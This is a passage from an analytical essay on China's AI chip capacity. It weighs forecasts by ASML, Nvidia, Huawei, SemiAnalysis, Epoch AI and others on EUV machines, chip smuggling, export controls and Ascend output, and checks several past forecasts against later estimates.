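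In July 2024 Fouquet thought China would struggle to recreate ASML's EUV machines, according to Fortune (2024). In another interview, summarised in PhoneArena's *CEO of chip company reveals how far behind China's chip making capabilities*, he said the lack of EUV put Chinese firms 10 to 15 years behind the West. That figure is too high for the chips. SMIC's N+3 process, which reached phones in late 2025, is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, which entered volume production in 2020, so the lag in density was about five years. Fouquet's range is more plausible for the machines. TSMC and its rivals began selling chips made with EUV in 2019, so Chinese foundries would be 11 years behind even if they began in 2030.

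In a May 2026 TechCrunch interview, which AIChief reproduces, Fouquet said that ASML had its first EUV picture 30 years ago and needed another 20 years to turn it into a manufacturing system. Asked about reports that former ASML engineers in China had reverse-engineered its machines, he replied that anyone doing so would first need one. At ASML's pace, a team with a first picture in 2025 would have a manufacturing system in about 2045. The Shenzhen team should be faster, but nobody has a good basis for saying by how much.

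ASML has commercial reasons both to play down Chinese competition and to warn of it. Playing it down reassures investors. Warning that export controls will produce a Chinese rival could help the company keep selling DUV machines in China, which it expected to provide more than 25% of its sales in 2025. Fouquet's predecessor, Peter Wennink, lobbied Western governments against tight restrictions. Fouquet's scepticism about Chinese EUV would weaken the case against controls, so it is unlikely to be lobbying for looser rules.

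### What to assume about things nobody can see

Chinese companies hide much important information, so every analyst has to decide how much to allow for what is hidden. McGuire doubled the highest public estimates he knew of to test whether his conclusion would still hold. ChinaTalk multiplied the overseas computing power it could trace by a factor to account for undiscovered deals. Epoch AI allowed for smuggled memory in its count of Ascend chips.

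Huang was less careful about the uncertainty over smuggling. He once said he was certain that nobody was smuggling or diverting Nvidia's chips to China (CBS News, 2026, *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*). On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia had a commercial reason not to investigate closely. Lawmakers who questioned him said he had credibility issues (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*).

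A day after the Senate hearing, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) argued in *No Red Flags* that smuggling was visible in public trade statistics. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country that made it. If a Taiwanese server goes to China through Malaysia, Taiwan reports an export to Malaysia and China reports an import from Taiwan. According to SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the article, the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China.

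That gap alone proves little, because the customs category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. SemiAnalysis therefore looked at prices. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs. SemiAnalysis estimated the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers. If each held eight chips of Nvidia's B200 generation, which ChinaTalk counts as 2.5 H100s apiece, they would supply about 550,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than 60% of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

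The price evidence is good, though licensed sales could account for a small part of the trade. SemiAnalysis's larger claim, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, rests partly on private data. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts is enough for about a million chips. ChinaTalk's median estimate of smuggled computing power was 452,000 H100-equivalents, and the top of its range was 1.3 million. ChinaTalk stopped counting at the end of 2025, so some of the difference may be real growth. SemiAnalysis also sells the data behind its estimate and campaigns for stricter enforcement.

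### Do export controls slow China or spur it?

Huang argues that controls help Huawei by sending it customers. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei, which funds its next chip, and their engineers find the faults in its software. Eventually Huawei could sell complete systems abroad and set standards there, as Huang thinks it did with 5G. He said in May 2025 that a $50 billion market was "effectively closed to US industry" and that the restrictions had strengthened Chinese competitors.

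Huawei's leaders broadly agree. Its chairman, Eric Xu, credited American sanctions with the growth of China's chip industry (Udinmwen, 2026, *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*), and Ren asked the *New York Times* to pass on his thanks to President Trump. Their agreement is weak evidence, because Huawei would gain a good deal if Washington decided that its controls on chipmaking tools and memory had backfired.

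The argument that export controls help Chinese suppliers is stronger for chipmaking tools than for chips. A Chinese factory that can buy the best foreign machine has little reason to risk its wafers on an untried local one. Once it fears losing supplies or servicing, it has a reason to test the local machine and tell the maker what is wrong with it. China's state programmes had tried for years to produce an immersion DUV machine that factories would use, but SMIC's trial and the first small-scale production came only in 2025 and 2026, after the controls had tightened. The timing fits the argument, although the earlier years of research may have produced results then anyway.

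The strong reply for AI chips is that a protected market helps a company that could sell more if its competitors went away, but Huawei already sells everything it can make. Xu says it can't meet demand even in China. A Maybank analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues says SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. So an imported H200 mostly adds to China's computing power and takes few sales from Huawei. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Limited supply also weakens the comparison with 5G. When Huawei was winning 5G contracts, TSMC could still make its chips, so Huawei could build the equipment it sold.

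Beijing also protects its chip market from foreign competition. Nvidia said in a regulatory filing that Chinese restrictions had left it unable to sell all the H200s it had licences for. Reuters reported in November that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. On paper, those chips have about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. Lifting American chip controls would therefore not restore Nvidia's old market in China.

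Huang's side can argue that the shortage will end, and that by the time CXMT makes more memory and SMIC more wafers, Chinese developers will have rewritten their software for Ascend and may see no reason to return to Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software could become competitive as developers use it and Huawei improves it, though this process has barely begun. Kok and colleagues found analysts who expect the November 2026 rule on remote access to slow China in the near term and then make its own chips a higher priority.

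The near-term effect is already visible. Wang estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of Chinese companies' computing power. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that this supply would grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Tencent told investors after the announcement that developing a future AI model could take longer, and Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Companies seldom give investors bad news without cause, but they could also be using the rule as an excuse for slow progress.

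The sides also differ over which controls they mean. Huang's argument is about finished chips and does not justify selling China EUV machines or HBM. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in July 2026, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so he has an interest too. A witness at a House hearing in January 2026 also warned that myths were leading policymakers towards a losing path, in testimony that appears in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) from FDD, a Washington research group.

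Nobody can observe how China would have done without export controls, so no measurement will settle whether they slow it down. For the years to about 2028, the evidence favours the view that they do, because they cover HBM and advanced chipmaking tools, which Huawei lacks most. The argument that controls help China in the longer term depends on how much faster they make Chinese suppliers learn, and the evidence for that is thinner. Trends in public funding are mixed. The Big Fund's third phase is much larger than its second, but direct subsidies to listed companies have fallen since 2022.

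### How forecasters express confidence

Fouquet's "many, many years" has no end date, so nobody can prove it wrong. Kessler deserves credit for giving an upper limit that was easy to test, though the figure now looks far too low. McGuire gave no probabilities but showed that his conclusion held even under assumptions he thought extreme. That method works well when the gap is very large, but when the answer is close, a moderate error in the assumptions could reverse it.

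Researchers who give ranges say the most about their uncertainty, but a range can mislead as well. ChinaTalk gives 90% confidence that China has between 1.8 million and 4.8 million H100-equivalents. The ends of that range are what one gets by adding up the low ends and the high ends of its four components:

| Component | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 |
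| Smuggled chips | 193,500 | 452,000 | 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Sum | about 1.75 million | about 2.8 million | about 4.8 million |

All four estimates would have to be too high, or too low, at the same time for the total to reach either end of the range. If the errors are independent, a better approximation is to square each component's distance from its median, add the squares and take the square root, which gives roughly 2.2 million to 4 million. But ChinaTalk also writes that it would be shocked if its total were accurate far beyond an order of magnitude, which implies a much wider range. The calculated range covers uncertainty about the inputs, while the warning also covers the possibility that the method is wrong. One news story about smuggling had already moved part of the estimate by 30%.

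Erich Grunewald's forecast for 2026 shows how a forecast's range can hold up even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. He expected China to acquire AI chips equivalent to about 320,000 B300s, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legally imported H200s to make up about 60% of the total and Huawei's Ascend chips about 25%. A B300 has about 3.4 times the peak processing performance of an H100, so those shares amount to roughly 650,000 H200s and Huawei chips equivalent to about 270,000 H100s.

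Nvidia shipped only small batches of H200s, while Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output for the year at 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 260,000 B300-equivalents from Huawei alone, which is within Grunewald's interval even without counting smuggled chips. He overestimated imports and underestimated Huawei, and the two errors largely cancelled out.

### Past forecasts against later evidence

Huawei does not publish how many chips it makes, so forecasts of its output can usually be checked only against later estimates. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025 is the middle of a modelled range, but SemiAnalysis reached almost the same number from supply data.

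| Forecast or belief | Later evidence | Error | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raimondo, September 2023: no evidence of 7 nm production "at scale" | SemiAnalysis forecast capacity of 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025 | Underrated China, if taken as a forecast | Too little data |
| Fouquet, April 2025: EUV "many, many years" away | Reuters' sources dated a prototype to early 2025, but it had made no working chips by December | Underrated China only if a prototype counts | Different question |
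| Kessler, June 2025: at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 | Epoch AI: 800,000 | Underrated China | Bad data or a narrower count |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025: about 300,000 Ascend chips in 2026 without foreign HBM | Epoch AI: 1.5 million from all sources | Underrated China | Different question, and a wrong model |
| McGuire, December 2025: 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025 in his central case | Epoch AI: 800,000 | Underrated China | Bad data |
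| Common belief until October 2024: SMIC made the Ascend 910B's dies | TechInsights found a TSMC die | Overrated China | Bad data |
| Expectations in 2024: a 5 nm or 6 nm chip in Huawei's Mate 70 | TechInsights found a 7 nm chip | Overrated China | Rumour |
| Press reports in 2025: SMIC was preparing to use EUV machines in production | The Shenzhen prototype had made no working chips by December | Overrated China | Confused a prototype with a production machine |
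| McGuire and Grunewald: large H200 imports in 2026 | Less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its second quarter | Overrated China's imports | Wrong model of Beijing |

Outsiders tended to underestimate how many chips Huawei could ship and to overestimate how much of the technology was Chinese. Huawei's stock of foreign dies and memory partly explains both errors. It let Huawei ship more chips than Chinese factories could have supported, and the finished chips made those factories look more capable than they were.

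Raimondo had claimed only a lack of evidence, but people who read her statement as a forecast that SMIC would stay a small producer were wrong. At an illustrative yield of 73%, 45,000 wafers would be enough for nearly 20 million Kirin 9000s chips a month.

Kessler's figure is harder to explain. If he meant chips made entirely from Chinese parts, 200,000 would have been too high for 2025, when China produced hardly any HBM. If he meant the number of dies SMIC could make, it was too low, because SemiAnalysis thought SMIC could supply a million 910Cs. He may have relied on poor information, or counted only one model. He was not simply playing down the threat, since he warned Congress against "a false sense of security" and said China was catching up quickly.

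McGuire's numbers for 2025 were wrong partly because he misread his sources. He described 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimate and credited SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000, but SemiAnalysis had put 2025 production at 805,000 three months earlier. The lower range resembles its forecast for 2026, when it expected foreign memory to run out. McGuire's "aggressive" case for 2025 matched the best later estimate. For 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million is halfway between his central case of one million and his high case of two million. His main conclusion still held, because he estimated that Huawei would have 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 on his high assumptions, and Epoch AI's estimate is just under 4%.

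He was less accurate about Beijing's motives. In 2025 he thought China was almost certainly refusing to import the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Washington then offered the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, and Beijing still held most of them back. Chinese officials may be bargaining for something better still, but the simpler explanation is that they want to guarantee customers for Chinese chips. Huang was closer to the truth when he said that Huawei would get a protected market, although he blamed Washington for it.

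The fear that Huawei would soon rival Nvidia has held up worse. McGuire reports that this fear was part of the Trump administration's reason for allowing H200 sales. A year later, Huawei was still producing less than a twentieth as much computing power as Nvidia and could not meet demand in China.

McGuire and Epoch AI may have overestimated the gap between the best chips in 2027 because they assumed Huawei would stick to its published roadmap. If Huawei releases the Ascend 960DT on its new, earlier date, the gap for most of 2027 will be about half the 17-fold gap they expected.
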